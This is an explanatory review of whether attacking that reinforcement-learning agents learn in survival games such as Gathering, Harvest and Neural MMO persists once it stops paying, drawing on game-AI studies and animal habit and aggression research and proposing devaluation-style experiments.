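# Whether Attacking Learned in Survival Games Persists Once It Stops Paying

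## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. In some games where several agents compete for food, they learn to attack one another, even though the game rewards them only for eating or staying alive. An agent that knocks out a rival has more food to itself, and agents eventually discover this by trial and error. It is less clear whether they keep attacking when researchers move them to a setting where attacking gains them nothing, either because food is plentiful or because all the agents share one pooled reward.

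Whether learned attacking persists is a different question from whether agents that train amid plenty from the start learn to attack at all. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, trained agents in Gathering, a game in which two agents collect apples and can knock each other out with a beam. They found no learned aggression when apples grew back faster than one agent could collect them. Those agents had never learned to attack, so the result doesn't show whether attacking persists once learned.

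### Policy, return and value

At each step of a game, the agent receives an observation, such as the part of the map it can see, and picks an action. It then receives a number, called the reward, and the next observation. The agent's policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network, and training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine what it computes. In *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction* (2018), Sutton and Barto compare a policy to what psychologists would call a set of stimulus–response associations, and they point out that the policy alone is enough to determine behaviour. An agent's current behaviour therefore depends on its current policy, whatever earned it reward in the past.

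Training aims at the return, which is the total reward over an episode (one play of the game from start to finish), usually with later rewards discounted. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning: An Overview*, writes the return from step t onwards as

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

where r is the reward at each step and the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives fifteen steps from now counts for 0.86. With γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts, and an agent with that setting could never learn an attack whose benefit comes later.

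No agent can see its return in advance, so most learning methods have it keep estimates. These estimates are values. Q(s, a), for instance, stands for the return to expect after taking action a in situation s. Leibo and colleagues used a standard rule for improving it:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

After each action, the agent moves its old estimate a fraction α of the way towards the sum of the reward it just received and the discounted value of the best action available in the new situation s′. Over many episodes, these updates pass credit for the apples an agent eats back to the earlier action that left those apples uncontested.

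Values are estimates of future reward, and Sutton and Barto stress that agents choose their actions based on these values. If the rewards change, a stored value stays the same until something updates it.

When several agents play a game, each agent's return also depends on what its co-players do. A co-player is any other agent in the same game, whether ally, rival or neither. Leibo and colleagues gave each agent its own network and let it treat the other agent as part of the environment. But the other agent is learning too. A path to the apples that was safe early in training may later lead into a rival's beam. So when researchers move agents to a new setting, both the rewards for actions and the other agents' behavior can change.

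### Attacks that earn reward and attacks that lead to it

Whether the game itself rewards attacking matters a great deal. MAgent2, the Farama Foundation's library of games for large numbers of agents, has an example of each kind. In *Battle*, an agent earns 5 for killing an opponent and 0.2 for each hit, and loses 0.1 for every attack, so even a hit that does not kill leaves it 0.1 ahead. In *Gather*, eating a piece of food earns 5, but killing another agent earns nothing, and each attack still carries a 0.1 penalty. The designers nonetheless expect agents to attack each other once food runs short. *MAgent* (2017), the paper that presented the original library, reports that the trained agents first rushed to the food, and then tried to kill each other whenever two came close.

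An attack is instrumental if the agent makes it because it leads to something else that earns reward. Attacks in Gather are instrumental because they lead to more food, whereas attacks in Battle earn reward directly. A Battle agent moved to a map full of food would still earn 5 for each kill, so it would not be surprising if it kept killing. Only an instrumental attack can stop being useful merely because food has become plentiful.

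For this reason, a fair amount of combat research can't serve as evidence on the question. *SCoUT* (2026), for instance, a study of communication among large teams of agents, uses Battle with the same rewards of 5 for a kill and 0.2 for a hit. Sutton and Barto illustrate the difference with chess. They advise rewarding a program only for winning, because one that also earns reward for taking pieces might find ways to take them even if it loses the game.

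Instrumental attack also differs from spite. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (2023) defines spite as a terminal preference for frustrating others' preferences. A terminal preference is one an agent has for its own sake. Psychologists draw a similar distinction for people. *Maladaptive Aggression*, a review focused on children and adolescents, describes the harm in instrumental aggression as a means to some advantage, not the goal. An agent in Gather can kill without spite. Long training on profitable attacks might still give an agent something like a taste for them, but that would need to be shown separately.

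### An apple patch, worked through

A small example shows exactly what "paying" means. A patch grows L apples per step. Two agents, A and B, stand beside it, and each can eat at most 0.5 apples per step. They share the yield equally, and any uneaten apples disappear. A can tag B, which makes A miss 5 steps of eating and then removes B for 25 steps. To keep the arithmetic simple, B never tags back, and for now there is no discounting.

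When L = 0.2 and A only eats for 30 steps, it gets 0.1 apples per step, or 3 in total. If it tags B, it gets nothing for 5 steps and then the whole 0.2 per step for 25 steps, or 5 in total. Tagging B therefore gains A 25 × 0.1 − 5 × 0.1 = 2.0 apples.

When L = 1.2, half the yield is 0.6, which is more than A can eat, so A already eats its maximum of 0.5 with B present. Removing B adds nothing, and A misses out on 5 × 0.5 = 2.5 apples during the 5 lost steps. A ends the 30 steps with 12.5 apples instead of 15.

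For yields between 0.5 and 1, A eats L/2 per step beside B and 0.5 alone, so the tag gains 25 × (0.5 − L/2) − 5 × L/2, or 12.5 − 15L, and breaks even at L of about 0.83. For yields below 0.5, the gain is 10L. The tag is therefore worth most at L = 0.5, where it gains 5 apples, and less when food is scarcer because there is less to take.

Discounting reduces the tag's value because the loss comes before the gain. At L = 0.2, the tag is worth 1.6 apples with γ = 0.99 and about 0.14 with γ = 0.9. Below a γ of roughly 0.87, it has negative value even when apples are scarce. This fits what Leibo and colleagues saw in Gathering, where agents attacked more readily when they discounted the future less.

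In the next case, the patch stays the same, but both agents receive the total that the pair eats. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes pure common interest from mixed motives, and pooling the apples moves A and B from mixed motives to pure common interest. At L = 0.2, one agent can eat the whole yield, so B eats it all while A is tagging, and A eats it all while B is away. The pair gets 6 apples in 30 steps whether or not A tags. At L = 1.2, both agents are needed to eat 1.0 apples per step. If A tags B, the pair loses 0.5 apples per step for the 5 steps of tagging and the 25 steps of B's absence, a total of 15 out of a possible 30.

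| Yield per step (L) | Each keeps its own apples: A's gain from a tag | Pooled apples: the pair's gain from a tag |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | +2.0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | +5.0 | 0 |
| 0.83 | 0 | −10 |
| 1.2 | −2.5 | −15 |

Transfer means moving a trained policy to a setting that differs from the one it trained in. An attack "stops paying" after transfer if it becomes neutral, neither raising nor lowering the return, or counterproductive, lowering the return. For an agent trained at L = 0.2 on its own apples, tagging becomes neutral if researchers pool the apples and counterproductive if they raise the yield to 1.2.

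Persistence would prove less if the attacks are neutral than if they lower the agent's reward. An agent loses nothing by making neutral attacks, so even perfectly accurate values would give it no reason to stop. If it keeps making attacks that lower its reward, it is doing worse than it could, and that calls for an explanation. Even a small penalty per attack, such as the 0.1 in Gather, makes every otherwise neutral tag slightly lower the agent's reward.

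Comparing an agent before and after transfer also requires a fair measure of how much it attacks. A raw count is a poor measure because it depends on how often a rival is present. If A tags B every time B returns, and B is present for 5 of every 30 steps, A makes one attack per 30 steps. If B's absence shortens from 25 steps to 10, the count doubles, even though A does the same thing when it meets B. The attack rate avoids this problem by counting attacks per unit of time in which a rival is present and can be attacked. Leibo and colleagues used a similar measure when they divided the number of beam shots by the time both agents were in play.

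### What can still change after transfer

Whether A, trained at L = 0.2, keeps tagging at L = 1.2 depends in part on what about A can still change.

Researchers may freeze the weights and run the policy in the new setting, which *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) calls zero-shot policy transfer. A fixed policy can still behave differently there because it responds to what the agent observes. If the patch was sometimes full during training, and A learned to leave B alone when it was, A may stop tagging as soon as it sees plenty of apples. If the yield never varied, A had no chance to learn that the usefulness of tagging depends on the supply of apples, and seeing B may be enough to make A tag it. A would then still be skilled but would pursue the wrong goal, a failure that researchers call goal misgeneralization.

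Training may instead continue. Each tag at L = 1.2 now yields 2.5 fewer apples than eating would have, and the update rule starts to lower its value. The question is then how long the attacks last, which a measurement on arrival cannot answer. *Probing Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning without Task Engineering* (2022) measures behavior both on arrival and after further training. Agents trained on the default versions of games were scored on variants of those games, first with no further training and then after more of it. New agents were also trained on the variants from scratch, for the same amount of play. An experiment on attacking could use the same design, with the newly trained agents showing how much attacking the new setting produces by itself.

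Between these two cases is an agent whose weights are fixed but which has a memory, so its network takes in a record of recent observations, actions and rewards along with the current observation. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) covers agents that use such a record to solve new tasks without changing their weights. An agent like this could tag B once, find that it eats no faster than before, and stop tagging B. But Run and Ding (2026) point out in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* that once the environment changes, older parts of the record may no longer describe it, and an agent that relies on them will make mistakes. If A arrives at the rich patch with a record of thirty profitable tags from the poor one, that record may lead it to tag again.

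Memory alone can greatly improve a language model's performance, though this was shown on tasks unrelated to attacking. In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) gave a language model streams of related tasks, such as fixing bugs in one code repository. When they kept its past attempts in the text it reads before acting, its average success rose from 28.8% to 49.4% without any change to its weights. Updating the weights as well raised it to 51.6%. Memory and weight updates can therefore operate together, so anyone who reports that an agent kept attacking "without further training" also has to say whether they cleared its memory.

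If A does keep tagging, the cause may be an outdated value, a misread cue, a learned preference for attacking, slow unlearning, continued return fire from B, or an old record in memory. Each cause requires different evidence. For example, an experiment with frozen weights can show that A misreads a cue, but not how quickly further training would correct the error.

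## What survival-game experiments have measured

Most experiments on learned attacking measure how much agents attack in the game they trained in. A few also test trained agents in a different version of the game or among different rivals, and these come closest to showing whether attacking persists.

### Attack rates in Gathering

In Gathering, each apple is worth 1 and grows back a set time after an agent eats it. An agent can move, turn, stand still or fire a beam straight ahead. Two hits take a rival out of the game for a while, but the hits don't change either agent's reward. Leibo and colleagues varied how long apples took to grow back and how long a removed agent stayed out. Slow regrowth makes apples scarce, and a long removal gives the attacker more time alone with them.

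Each agent learned with a deep Q-network, which estimates the future reward of each action from the part of the map in view. After 40 million steps of training, agents fired more often where apples were scarcer or removals lasted longer. These differences appeared early in training and mostly lasted. When learning changed how often agents fired, it almost always raised the rate.

That last finding concerns how attacking increases while it is profitable. It isn't evidence that attacking is hard to unlearn, because the regrowth time stayed the same throughout a training run and an agent that had learned to attack profitably never had a reason to stop.

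Some of the firing during training was also random. To keep exploring, agents picked a random action on a share of steps that fell from all of them at the start to one in ten at the end. The beam is one of eight actions, so by the end an agent that never chose to fire would still fire on about one step in 80. Anyone comparing attack rates before and after transfer should switch this exploration off, or at least keep it the same in both settings.

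In Gathering, agents with larger networks attacked more. Leibo and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of aiming, because an agent can learn to collect apples while almost ignoring its rival but has to track the rival to tag it. In Wolfpack, a second game in which two wolves earn more by catching prey together, larger networks made agents cooperate more, so they did not make agents more selfish in general. Agents that learned from a larger store of past experience attacked less in Gathering, apparently because the extra experience helped them more with dodging than with aiming. The effect of discounting depended on the apple supply, since even the most patient agents did not learn to attack when apples were very plentiful.

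### Scarcity-trained policies at other levels of abundance

The same study contains the closest thing to a transfer test, although Leibo and colleagues ran it to find out whether Gathering is a social dilemma, in which each player is tempted or frightened into acting selfishly even though everyone would do better by cooperating. They took one set of policies trained with plentiful apples and short removals, which attacked little, and another set trained with scarce apples and long removals, which attacked a lot. For every combination of regrowth time and removal time they tested, they drew policies from both sets, had them play each other for an episode, and recorded what each earned, repeating this until the averages settled. Some scarcity-trained policies therefore played in games where apples were much more plentiful than in training.

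Each combination yields four average payoffs:

| | Against an abundance-trained policy | Against a scarcity-trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| An abundance-trained policy earns | R | S |
| A scarcity-trained policy earns | T | P |

The game counts as a social dilemma if R is greater than both P and S, 2R is greater than T + S, and players have a motive to attack, which can be greed (T > R), fear of being the only peaceful player (P > S), or both. Most of the combinations that met these conditions were Prisoner's Dilemmas, in which both motives are present.

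Those cases cannot show that attacks persist after they stop raising the attacker's payoff. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, T is greater than R, so the scarcity-trained policy got a higher payoff against a peaceful rival than a second peaceful policy would have, and its aggression probably still helped it. Combinations where T was no higher than R are more interesting, because there the aggressive policy had no advantage against a peaceful rival. For all these matches, Leibo and colleagues reported payoffs but no attack rates, so the study does not show whether the scarcity-trained policies kept firing when apples were plentiful.

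Payoffs are a poor substitute for attack rates because a low payoff can have causes other than attacks. Suppose that on a rich map, two policies trained in abundance collect 100 apples each, while two trained in scarcity collect 80 each. The second pair may have attacked each other and each spent a fifth of the episode knocked out. Or they may never have fired, and collected slowly because they had learned to forage where apples were rare.

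Comparing R with S would be more informative. When apples grow back faster than both agents can eat them, a rival can do little harm to a peaceful agent except by tagging it, so if S were far below R on such a map, the scarcity-trained policy would probably still be attacking. But the published summary plots only the differences T − R and P − S, which aren't enough to calculate the gap between R and S. A count of beam shots would have been better still, and the researchers already had that measure from their first experiment.

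### Fighters and foragers in Neural MMO

Neural MMO is a larger survival game, modelled on online role-playing games, in which up to 128 agents share a map. *Neural MMO* (Suarez, Du and colleagues, 2019) gave agents a reward of 1 for every step they stayed alive and nothing for fighting. Agents use up food and water at every step and lose health once either runs out. Food comes from forest tiles, which hold 5 units each and grow back slowly.

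Attacking helps an agent survive in two ways. Each point of damage transfers one point of food and one of water from the victim to the attacker, and a dead victim no longer competes for food. *Neural MMO v1.3* (Suarez, Du and colleagues, 2020), a paper on a later version of the game, says that agents attack to take resources and "cull the competition".

Because attacks can also steal food and water, a transfer test is harder to set up here than in Gathering. Extra forest would reduce the benefit of removing rivals, but stealing could still be worthwhile. A close-range hit does 10 damage, so it can take up to 10 units of food, twice what a forest tile holds, and up to 10 of water. Before calling an attack neutral on a rich map, an experimenter would have to check that stealing no longer helps, or switch it off.

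Suarez and colleagues trained some populations with combat and others only to forage. The foragers' networks still produced attack choices, but the game ignored them. To compare the populations, the researchers put them in the same world and measured how long the agents lived. In the foraging tournaments, agents from larger training populations always outperformed those from smaller ones. When the researchers enabled combat, all the populations trained with combat easily beat all those trained only to forage.

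The researchers describe the combat result as a sanity check. It doesn't test persistence, because the foragers were the ones moved to a world with new rules, while the fighters stayed in one where attacking still helped them. An agent's lifespan also doesn't measure how often it attacks. Even a count of attacks might have meant little in this version, because the game's list of actions includes standing still but not holding fire. It seems an agent could avoid attacking only by staying out of range.

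Two later competitions tested policies on maps and opponents they had not encountered before. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Robustness and Generalization in Multi-Agent Systems*, report that some entries ranked high against the organisers' built-in opponents but lost their advantage against other entrants. However, teams earned up to 21 points for defeating other players, so their attacks were not only a means to other goals.

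Choe, Suárez and colleagues (2025), in *Results of the NeurIPS 2023 Neural MMO Competition on Multi-task Reinforcement Learning*, scored entries by the share of assigned tasks their agents completed. The best entry completed 17% of tasks when it controlled every agent on the map, and 25% when it shared the map with other entries, most of them weaker. The same policy can therefore score quite differently depending on which other agents are on the map. During training, one of the two winning teams tried to discourage its agents from damaging other players, hoping they would live longer, but saw no significant improvement. Neither competition compared attack rates before and after a change that made attacking less useful.

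### When attacks protect a shared stock

In a group of games known as Harvest, a high attack rate can be a sign of unselfish behavior, although it is usually taken as a sign of selfishness. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) introduced the original version. Apples grow back faster when more apples are left around them. An empty spot has a 10% chance of regrowth per step with more than four apples nearby, a 1% chance with one or two, and no chance with none, so a patch eaten bare stays bare until the episode ends. One hit from an agent's beam removes another agent for 25 steps, and hits carry no reward or penalty.

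Training went through three phases. For about the first 900 episodes, apples stayed plentiful, and the agents found no benefit in tagging and soon stopped. Then they became so good at harvesting that they stripped the map, and at the worst point collected less than half as much as when acting at random. From about episode 1,500, they learned that tagging a rival when apples were very scarce left more for themselves. As training went on, they began to tag one another "in situations of greater and greater abundance".

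Attacking appears to have spread here from scarcity to plenty, but the agents were still learning, and tagging in the richer situations may well have benefited them. Tagging took some agents out of the game, so fewer were harvesting at any one time and the apples could recover. The total harvest rose back to slightly above its original level. When Perolat and colleagues disabled tagging in a parallel experiment, agents often exhausted the apples before the episode ended. A patch in Harvest, unlike one in Gathering, may therefore be full only because an agent has kept the others away.

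Pooling the rewards would not necessarily make these attacks useless either. Perolat and colleagues compared the payoffs for different mixtures of policies that tagged and policies that did not. Late in training, each agent did better by tagging, whatever the others did. The group did best when seven agents refrained and the rest tagged. Some tagging would therefore still have benefited an agent rewarded with the group's total, so continuing to tag after such a change would not by itself be a failure to adapt.

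Two studies from 2026 show how hard it is to interpret attack counts in Harvest. In *Investigating the Impact of Subgraph Social Structure Preference on the Strategic Behavior*, Gao and Ventresca (2026) placed agents in small networks and rewarded each one for its neighbours' apples as well as its own. In their version, firing subtracts 1 from the attacker's reward and being hit subtracts 50 from the victim's. The agents with the most neighbours often fired the most and collected the fewest apples. In one five-agent network, the two best-connected agents ended up firing about 20 times per episode, compared with 5, 6 and 18 for the others. Gao and Ventresca interpret this as protection, with the agents giving up apples of their own to stop others from stripping the patch.

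In a star-shaped network, where one agent is linked to all the others, the central agent learned this kind of policing in only two of five training runs. In the other three, the outer agents fired at one another indiscriminately, and the group's total was the lowest of any network. Firing can therefore help or harm the group, depending on the run. But these agents were rewarded for their neighbours' success, so the result does not show that agents rewarded only for their own apples would fire to protect anyone.

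The second study, *Gossip Agents* (Wu and Silva, 2026), suggests that attacks do not always protect the apple stock. It attributes sustainable play in Harvest to excluding rivals, in line with the 2017 results. But its baseline agents, which received only apple rewards and could use the beam, kept depleting the apples. Their average harvest peaked at about 67 and then fell to about 50. Other agents also received rewards or penalties for their reputation, which suffered if they took the last apples or fired at agents in good standing. These agents harvested more than 110 each and spent less time knocked out. Because conservation improved as fighting decreased, an experimenter can't assume that a given group's attacks are protecting the apples.

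Attacking in Harvest doesn't always increase with training either. *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* (2026) reports the total number of zaps during training for several learning algorithms, and it fell towards zero for all but two of them. In that version, a zap only moves the victim to a random starting point, which does less to clear the field than removing the victim for 25 steps. The figures are also raw counts, not attack rates.

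A simpler test of persistence would avoid the problem by using apples that grow back at a fixed rate no matter how many the agents eat, as in Gathering. An experimenter who uses Harvest needs to supplement the attack rate with a second run in which the same agents cannot fire. If the group harvests less in that run, the attacks were doing some good.

### The state of the direct evidence

A direct test of whether attacking persists would be to train agents in a game where killing rivals benefits them, freeze their weights, move them to a version with abundant food or shared rewards, and measure their attack rate. A limited search of preprints up to December 2026 found no such study. One may exist that describes the experiment in different terms, but the best-known survival-game papers do not include it.

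Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, recorded attacks in evolving populations, the largest of which exceeded 60,000 agents. The agents receive no reward. Those that gather enough resources reproduce, and their offspring inherit slightly altered networks. An agent that kills another can eat what the victim leaves behind. Sighted agents attacked less often than blind ones, but about 75% of their attacks killed. A drop in the attack rate can therefore mean better aim rather than less predation, so a transfer test should record kills as well as attacks. Bejjani and colleagues did not move the evolved agents to a world where killing was no longer useful.

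*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) measured how often agents chose conflict when they could also reach their goal without it. Agents saved later in training avoided conflict more often than those saved earlier, and did no worse for it when they played against copies of themselves. This is the opposite of the trend in Gathering and shows that more training does not always lead to more fighting. But the test compares agents at different stages of training and does not follow one agent from scarcity to plenty. The aggressive agents in *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) had trained beside others that earned extra reward for zapping. Its tests place them with unfamiliar players but keep the supply of resources the same.

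The closest match in design is *Eco-evolutionary Dynamics of Non-episodic Neuroevolution in Large Multi-agent Environments* (Hamon, Nisioti and Moulin-Frier, 2023). The researchers let agents evolve in a large shared world, then took a random sample and placed each one alone in small test worlds with different amounts of food. They measured greediness, meaning how readily an agent consumed the food within reach. They could not measure attacking in these tests because each agent was alone.

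Some of the sampled agents were greedier when food was scarce and held back when it was plentiful. The others behaved much the same in both worlds, with no statistically significant difference. Both groups came from the same population and had evolved under the same conditions. If attacking varies in the same way, an average attack rate after transfer could hide that some agents stop completely while others carry on as before, so the test would need to report each agent separately.

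Gathering already provides most of what the direct experiment needs. Researchers could run the scarcity-trained policies, with exploration switched off, on a map where apples grow back faster than two agents can eat them, and measure how often they attack. Abundance-trained policies on the same map would provide a baseline, since they never learned to attack for food. In the shared-reward version, the attack rate could change only with further training, because a frozen policy that does not observe its rewards cannot respond when they are pooled.

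## Stored values, planning, and the test that tells habit from choice

If researchers ran the scarcity-trained Gathering policies on a rich map and the agents kept firing, the result alone would not explain why. The agents might be acting on values they stored when attacking raised their reward, or they might be working out the consequences of each shot and getting them wrong. Psychologists have a test that distinguishes these two cases in animals, and with some changes it would work on game agents.

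### Two routes to the same attack

A model-free agent, like those in Gathering, looks up a stored estimate of each action's value, called a cached value. A model-based agent learns what each action leads to and what reward follows, and uses this model to predict the results of its options before it picks one.

The apple patch shows how the two differ. After long training at L = 0.2, a model-free A has stored values of about 5 apples for tagging B and about 3 for just eating. Neither value includes information about how fast apples grow or how long B stays away. When researchers raise the yield to 1.2, the stored values don't change, so tagging still looks 2.0 apples better.

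A model-based A stores the yield, its own eating limit and the length of B's absence. At L = 1.2, it calculates that tagging B would now leave it 2.5 apples worse off, so it stops. It does this only if its model contains the new yield. If the model still has L = 0.2, the same calculation gives a gain of 2.0 apples, and A attacks just like the agent with cached values.

A planner that gradually revises its estimate of the yield could even have more reason to attack at first. As the estimate climbs from 0.2 to 0.5, the calculated gain from a tag rises from 2.0 apples to 5.0. The gain falls back to 2.0 at an estimate of 0.7 and turns negative only above about 0.83. Attacks soon after transfer therefore don't prove that an agent relies on cached values.

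*Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024) explains why planners usually transfer better. When one part of the environment changes, such as when a route is blocked, an agent's model usually needs to change in only one place. A cached value sums up a long stretch of future reward, so one change can make many cached values wrong, and the agent needs much more learning to correct them. In the patch, the planner has one number to correct. But good models are hard to learn and planning takes computing time, which is why much of modern reinforcement learning is model-free.

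Some agents fall in between. They use the successor representation, which stores predictions about the future separately from the rewards. In one variant, A would store how many apples it expects to eat after each action (5 after a tag, 3 otherwise) and, separately, that an apple is worth 1. If apples became worthless, A would multiply both predictions by 0 and immediately have no reason to tag. If the yield rose to 1.2 instead, A would keep tagging because the stored 5 and 3 would be out of date.

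*Navigation through the complex world* (Mugan, Amemiya and colleagues, 2023), a review of how animals make decisions, describes the same pattern. An agent that uses the successor representation adapts quickly when rewards change but slowly when the consequences of its actions change. Abundance changes the consequences of a tag but not the value of an apple. Such an agent could therefore adapt well to new rewards and still keep attacking when apples are plentiful.

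### Outcome devaluation in animals and people

The psychologists' test is outcome devaluation, which Adams and Dickinson used with rats in 1981. First, the animal learns that an action, such as pressing a lever, earns food. Then the experimenters make the food unattractive. In the classical version that Mugan and colleagues describe, they pair it with an injection of lithium chloride, which makes the animal ill. Finally, they let the animal perform the action again, but deliver no food.

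Withholding the food matters because an animal that received it could learn directly that the action now leads to something bad, and even a stored value would start to fall. Without the food, the animal has to combine two things it learned separately, that the action produces this food and that the food is no longer any good. Psychologists call the action goal-directed if the animal stops and a habit if it carries on.

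When the outcome of an action is devalued, animals usually stop performing the action if their training was limited, but often carry on if it was extensive. Mugan and colleagues explain this as a shift in control from a planning system to a habit system. Brain experiments support this explanation. When researchers disrupt the dorsolateral striatum, a region involved in habits, animals' actions remain sensitive to devaluation.

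Animals can also abandon a routine if they experience the new consequences. In another task that Mugan and colleagues review, rats run down a central track and turn left or right for food. The rule for which turn leads to food changes without a signal. With practice, the rats' paths become nearly identical from run to run. After the rule changes, the rats again hesitate and vary their paths at the turn, and later settle into a new routine.

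The evidence that long training produces habits is weaker for people. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) reports that de Wit and colleagues tried five times to produce habits in healthy people by training them far beyond what learning required, and failed each time.

Schulz and Scheuber also describe an experiment by Gillan and colleagues on patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder. After being told that some outcomes were now worthless, the patients kept responding for them more often than healthy participants did. But the patients knew less about which response earned which outcome, so they may have continued because of that poor understanding rather than unusually strong habits. A game agent could keep tagging for the same reason if it had learned that tagging leads to more reward but not that it does so by leaving more apples.

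Miller and colleagues propose a rival account in which habits come from repetition, not from stored values. An action grows stronger simply because the animal has performed it often and recently. The standard update rule for stored values has no such repetition effect. Under that rule, a thousand useless tags would make the estimated value of tagging more accurate but no higher.

A purely model-free agent also has no planning system for habits to displace. Once it had learned to tag, it would fail a devaluation test whether its training was brief or long. So the finding that extensive training makes animals more habitual is not, by itself, a reason to expect longer-trained game agents to be more persistent.

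### Pigeons that attacked for food

Psychologists have also studied attacks that earn food directly. In *Conditioning of the Aggressive Behavior of Pigeons by a Fixed-Interval Schedule*, Azrin and Hutchinson (1967) gave hungry pigeons food for attacking another pigeon. The more often attacks earned food, the more time the birds spent attacking. The behavior faded once the food stopped, which psychologists call extinction.

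In *The Effects of Two Response-Elimination Procedures on Reinforced and Induced Aggression*, Flory, Smith and Ellis (1977) compared two ways of ending such attacks. Their pigeons first earned food by pecking a stuffed pigeon while a red and a green light alternated. Then the food stopped altogether under one light, and under the other it came only if the bird had not attacked for 30 seconds.

The first change made attacks neutral, because there was no food to gain or lose. Under the second, each attack delayed the next meal. The pigeons' attacks fell to low levels at about the same rate under both. The drop in the neutral case is encouraging, because an agent with accurate values has no reason to stop attacking when attacks are neutral. The pigeons may have stopped because pecking takes effort, which would act like a small penalty on each attack.

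These experiments show that an animal can give up rewarded attacks when it experiences the new consequences, but not what it would do before that experience, which is what a devaluation test measures.

### Attacks provoked by the loss of food

Some of Flory and colleagues' pigeons attacked less at first, like the others, but then resumed attacking, both after food deliveries and at the start of the periods without food. In the first phase, these birds had often attacked just after a food delivery, when the next meal was still some way off. Flory and colleagues conclude that ending the reward may eliminate attacks that earn food but do relatively little to reduce attacks that the feeding schedule provokes.

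An earlier experiment had shown this second kind of attack on its own. In *Extinction-induced aggression*, Azrin, Hutchinson and Hake (1966) trained pigeons to peck a key for food and alternated periods with and without food. When the food stopped, the pigeons attacked a nearby bird, although attacking had never earned them anything. *Avian Emotions*, a review of fear and frustration in birds, quotes a description of hard pecks to the throat and head, especially around the eyes.

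The attacks lasted longer when the pigeons had received more food rewards beforehand, and became shorter as more time passed after the last reward. Pigeons that had eaten their fill attacked less. Birds raised alone attacked too, so past competition with other pigeons could not explain the behavior. Azrin and colleagues concluded that the change from food to no food was unpleasant in itself and caused the aggression. *Frustrative nonreward*, a review of research on frustration, lists similar reactions in monkeys, mice, fish, cows and squirrels.

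In *Schedule-induced aggression as a function of fixed-ratio value*, Cherek and Pickens (1970) varied how many pecks a pigeon had to make for each food delivery. The pigeons attacked when the number went up but not when it went down. The attacks peaked several days after the increase, then gradually fell to their original level. A move to abundance resembles food becoming easier to get, so this kind of frustration gives no reason to expect attacks after such a move.

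A devaluation test would be harder to interpret in animals, because its last step withholds food, and that alone can provoke attacks. Experimenters would need to compare the animals with a second group whose food had kept its value and that was also tested without food. The agents in Gathering have no built-in reaction to losing food, so they would show this effect only if training had produced it.

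### An abandoned behavior that came back

Pigeons can also return to a behavior they had dropped, apparently for a new reason. In *Contingency Adduction of "Symbolic Aggression" by Pigeons*, Andronis, Layng and Goldiamond (1997) trained four pigeons to peck switching keys that reduced the number of pecks needed for food. The researchers then rewired the keys to affect only the empty chamber next door. The pigeons kept pecking the keys in long runs at first, but stopped completely by the fourth or fifth session.

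Next, the researchers put another pigeon in that chamber. One key now made the neighbour work harder for food, and the other made its work easier. As long as both birds had to make a fixed number of pecks for each meal, three of the four never touched the keys in 35 sessions, and the fourth touched them only a few times per session.

The researchers then switched to a schedule on which food became available every 40 seconds, an arrangement known to provoke aggression in pigeons. All four birds began pecking the keys again. The key that made the neighbour work harder received about ten times as many pecks as the other. The pecking gained them no food, since they were already getting it as fast as the schedule allowed.

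A stored value from the original training can't easily explain this, because the pigeons had already stopped using the keys when the keys stopped being useful. An experimenter who sees attacks return after a change of setting therefore shouldn't assume that the old training has resurfaced. A low attack rate in one new setting also doesn't guarantee a low rate in the next.

Some animals find attacking rewarding in itself. *Translational models of adaptive and excessive fighting*, a review of research on aggression, reports that insects, fish, reptiles and mammals will work for the chance to attack an opponent. In *Attack Repertoires in Outbred Male CD1-Mice Are Associated with Nucleus Accumbens Neuroligin-2*, aggressive male mice learned to press a lever for access to a younger, subordinate male. They pressed more and attacked more over seven days.

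If such a mouse kept attacking after experimenters devalued its food, the test couldn't show whether it attacked out of habit or because it wanted the fight. In Gathering, only apples earn reward, so an agent would have to learn during training to value attacking for its own sake.

### Devaluing an attack in a game

Researchers can adapt the test to game agents either by making the apples worthless or by leaving their value alone and arranging the game so that removing a rival yields no extra apples.

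For the first version, they would train A at L = 0.2 until it reliably tags B. Then they would remove B and let A eat apples that no longer earn reward, while its weights keep updating. Finally, they would bring B back, freeze the weights and measure the attack rate. A second copy of A would go through the same steps with apples that kept their value.

If apples are A's only source of reward in this version and they become worthless, every action is worth 0, so a planner has no reason to prefer one over another. An agent that picked at random among Gathering's eight actions would fire on about one step in eight, which could be more often than it did when apples had value. Penalizing each shot slightly from the start of training would solve this.

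The other pitfall is that a neural network uses the same weights for many situations. Learning that apples are worthless could change its estimate of tagging's value even if the agent made no connection between tags and apples. To check for this, researchers could devalue a second food that tagging never affected. If tagging fell as much as it did when apples were devalued, the drop after apples lost their value would be weak evidence of planning.

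The second version is closer to a move to abundance, because the apples keep their value and only the benefit of attacking changes. Suppose that at L = 0.2, B's half of the yield disappears whenever B is away. A then eats 0.1 apples per step with or without B, so when it tags B, it misses 0.5 apples over the 5 steps it loses and gains nothing. While B is present, the patch looks the same as it did in training, so A can't respond to a visible change in the supply.

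In the middle step, the experimenters would remove B at random times, so A could learn without tagging that B's absence brings no extra apples. A planner can then infer that tagging no longer pays, because its model already includes that a tag sends B away. A model-free agent would learn only that "B is away" is worth less than before. It would lower the value of tagging only after tagging again and experiencing what follows, and with frozen weights that value cannot change.

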